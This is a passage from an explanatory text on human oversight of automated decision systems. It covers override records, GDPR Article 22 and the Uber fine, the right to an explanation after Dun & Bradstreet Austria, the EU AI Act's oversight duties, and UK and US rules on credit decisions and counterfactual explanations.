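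The record should then show the recommendation, the manager's decision, the reason for it, and what the manager expects to happen. It should also sort the reason into one of a few categories, such as a wrong input, missing information, a goal the system doesn't include, or a rule that is too strict. To avoid making disagreement the harder choice, the owner can require the same short record for a random sample of accepted recommendations. Whoever reads the records should not benefit from managers following the recommendations more often, which rules out the software's vendor.

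Different recurring reasons for overrides call for different fixes. If managers keep adding guests for trade fairs, the forecast should include a calendar of events. If surgeons keep moving a child's operation past its 9:00 limit, the hospital should ask whether the limit has to be strict. If overrides follow last year's habits and do no better than the system, staff should get training or less discretion.

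Missing aims are harder to repair. Suppose the hotel's manager has chosen 70 discounted rooms on 20 ordinary nights and recorded "goodwill" each time. That choice is best only if each refusal costs the hotel between about €43 and €48 in later bookings. If a survey of guests supports a figure in that range, the owner can put a cost of €45 per refusal into the objective. Alternatively, the owner can add a constraint that at least 70 rooms go at a discount. Both produce the manager's plan on an ordinary night, but they differ when a conference raises the mean forecast to 50:

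| Change to the model | Rooms held back, ordinary night | Rooms held back, conference night | Expected revenue given up on the conference night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37 | 47 | €0 |
| Cost of €45 per refusal | 30 | 40 | €193 |
| At least 70 discounted rooms | 30 | 30 | €843 |

The constraint is simpler to explain and check, but expensive on busy nights. The cost adapts to demand, but it depends on an estimate that may be wrong. Before either is adopted, rerunning the past year's nights under each version would show the owner which plans would have changed. Someone other than the manager should approve the change, since it will apply on nights that nobody reviews.

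### GDPR Article 22 and the Uber fine

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, regulates some of these decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR gives the example of the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Refusing someone a discounted hotel room is unlikely to have a significant enough effect to qualify.

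Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

An organisation cannot avoid the rule by appointing a nominal reviewer. Guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018 call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. The Dutch authority's guidance of July 2025 requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). A reviewer who sees only the score would find it difficult to consider all these factors.

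In its SCHUFA judgment of 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a credit agency's score can be the automated decision, even though a lender makes the final decision. Bristows' *Who is making the automated decisions* explains that the lender drew strongly on the score, and that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. By the same reasoning, having a company's own reviewers check a decision might not take it outside Article 22 if they nearly always follow the system. Their agreement with the system doesn't prove that they approve its outputs without checking, because the system may usually be right. Evidence that they catch planted errors would help the company show that they do check.

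The Dutch authority applied Article 22 to Uber in August 2026 and fined it €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software suspended accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and the authority found that it closed some permanently when ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were blocked. The authority also found that Uber had breached Article 13 by telling drivers too little about the automated decisions.

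*Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that received the complaint, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disputes part of this. According to Newsbeast's *Πρόστιμο 825 εκατ. ευρώ στην Uber για αυτοματοποιημένες διακοπές συνεργασίας με οδηγούς*, the company says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Uber has ended the practices and appealed against the fine, and the courts have not yet given a final ruling.

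If the authority's findings stand, the case is simple because there were no reviewers to assess, so it gives little guidance on how much time or authority a reviewer needs. Uber told Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that its policies include human reviews. Those reviews could be assessed against the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out.

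Giving a counterfactual explanation does not exempt a decision from the ban in Article 22. Uber could have told each driver exactly what rating would have kept the account open, and the decision would still have involved no human. Where an exception to the ban applies, the explanation can help a driver contest the decision, for example by showing that the account would have stayed open without a few malicious ratings, but a person must still hear the challenge.

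### The right to an explanation after Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. The phrase appears only in recital 71, part of the law's introduction, while Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that Article 15 includes a right to an explanation of an automated decision.

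The case concerned a woman in Austria whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract for €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her as a poor risk. When she asked how it had done so, the agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. An expert for the Austrian court thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value.

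The CJEU took a different approach. It requires the organisation to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, but the organisation must still give an explanation when the process is complex.

In paragraph 62 of the judgment, the CJEU said the Austrian court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell the woman how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the CJEU did not require counterfactuals or say that one is always enough. It left the finding to the national court, limited the remark to profiling of this kind, and offered it as one possibility among others.

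A single counterfactual may well not be enough. If the lender tells the refused applicant that an income of £45,000 would have got the loan approved, the applicant learns that income mattered, but not that debt did. The lender may also have chosen the counterfactual that suits it. An answer that lists the data used and gives the results of changing both income and debt would be much safer.

The Dutch authority takes a similar view in draft guidelines of April 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), one technique the guidelines list is to explain how the data would have to change for the result to differ, though they warn that organisations may need to add other information. They recommend giving a short overview first, with details a click away. They also distinguish an explanation of the individual result from a general account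 of the process, which organisations should offer without being asked.

Paragraph 62 refers only to changes in personal data, so it fits optimised plans less well than credit scores. Suppose a hospital's software gives a patient a late date for surgery because another patient's operation takes up the theatre. One more hour of theatre time would have produced an earlier date, but perhaps no change in the first patient's own data would have. The hospital could still describe the effect of theatre time under the wider duty to explain the procedure and principles it applied. However, a full answer might also reveal something about the other patient.

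For such conflicts, including those over trade secrets, the CJEU requires the organisation to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria's rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. A lender therefore can't refuse to explain just because it fears manipulation by applicants or reconstruction of its model. Under the Dutch draft, it would have to give concrete grounds for any limit and tell the applicant that the explanation is incomplete.

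### The EU AI Act

The rights in the GDPR belong to the person affected, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, concerns the reviewer. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants, and some ways of allocating tasks to workers. It does not list hotel pricing or railway timetables, but it could cover software that assigns shifts according to each worker's behaviour. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

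The reviewer must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

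Sterz and colleagues, who examined a nearly final version of the law, find most of their conditions in these articles but call the list in Article 14 a loose collection. The list includes one psychological bias but omits others, barely covers reviewers' motivation to do the job properly, and doesn't mention understanding the system's inputs. The last omission is serious for an optimised decision system because a wrong forecast can produce a plan that looks reasonable on its own.

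A counterfactual explanation would help a provider meet Article 14, because it makes the output easier to interpret and draws attention to the inputs. It would not satisfy the article on its own, because a reviewer who knows which forecast would change the plan also needs a working override button.

Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that made them. The explanations must cover the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out. The right applies to decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions in which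 a human took a real part. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) suggests that Article 86 may make counterfactual explanations more important. These explanations can identify main elements of a decision, such as income or debt. But an applicant who is told "an income of £45,000 would have been enough" still doesn't know whether the software refused the loan or only advised a loan officer who also considered other things. The lender has to explain the software's role as well.

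Borrowers may also rely on the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) considers the GDPR's similar wording an important guide to what an explanation under the directive must contain, although not all lawyers agree. If courts follow that approach, paragraph 62 will also matter under the directive.

### Britain and the United States

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 narrows the general restriction on solely automated decisions that the country inherited from the EU. The new restriction mainly covers decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Companies can make most other significant decisions automatically if they give people information about the decision and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

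The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The quality of the review therefore matters in Britain too, but a company without effective reviewers has an easier alternative there than in the EU, because it can often admit that the decision is automated and offer a review afterwards. A counterfactual explanation would help to inform people and help them prepare a challenge, but the Act does not require one, and providing one would not count as human intervention.

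The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but for decades it has required lenders to give reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons, or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Citing internal policy or a failure to reach the required score isn't enough. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision, and it does not entitle the applicant to a human review.

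These reasons are not counterfactuals. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to name a factor, such as length of residence, without explaining how it counted against the applicant. One way of choosing the factors that the commentary accepts is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose the lender in the earlier example uses this method, and people who only just pass earn £41,000 and owe £8,000 on average. The refused applicant, with an income of £30,000 and debts of £10,000, is 11 points behind them on income and 4 on debt. The lender would list income first in the notice and probably mention debt as well.

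The smallest change in the applicant's data involved only income. If the lender sent that counterfactual instead of the notice, it might leave out a principal reason and break the rule. If the lender sent both, the applicant would learn the £45,000 figure, which the law does not require the lender to disclose.
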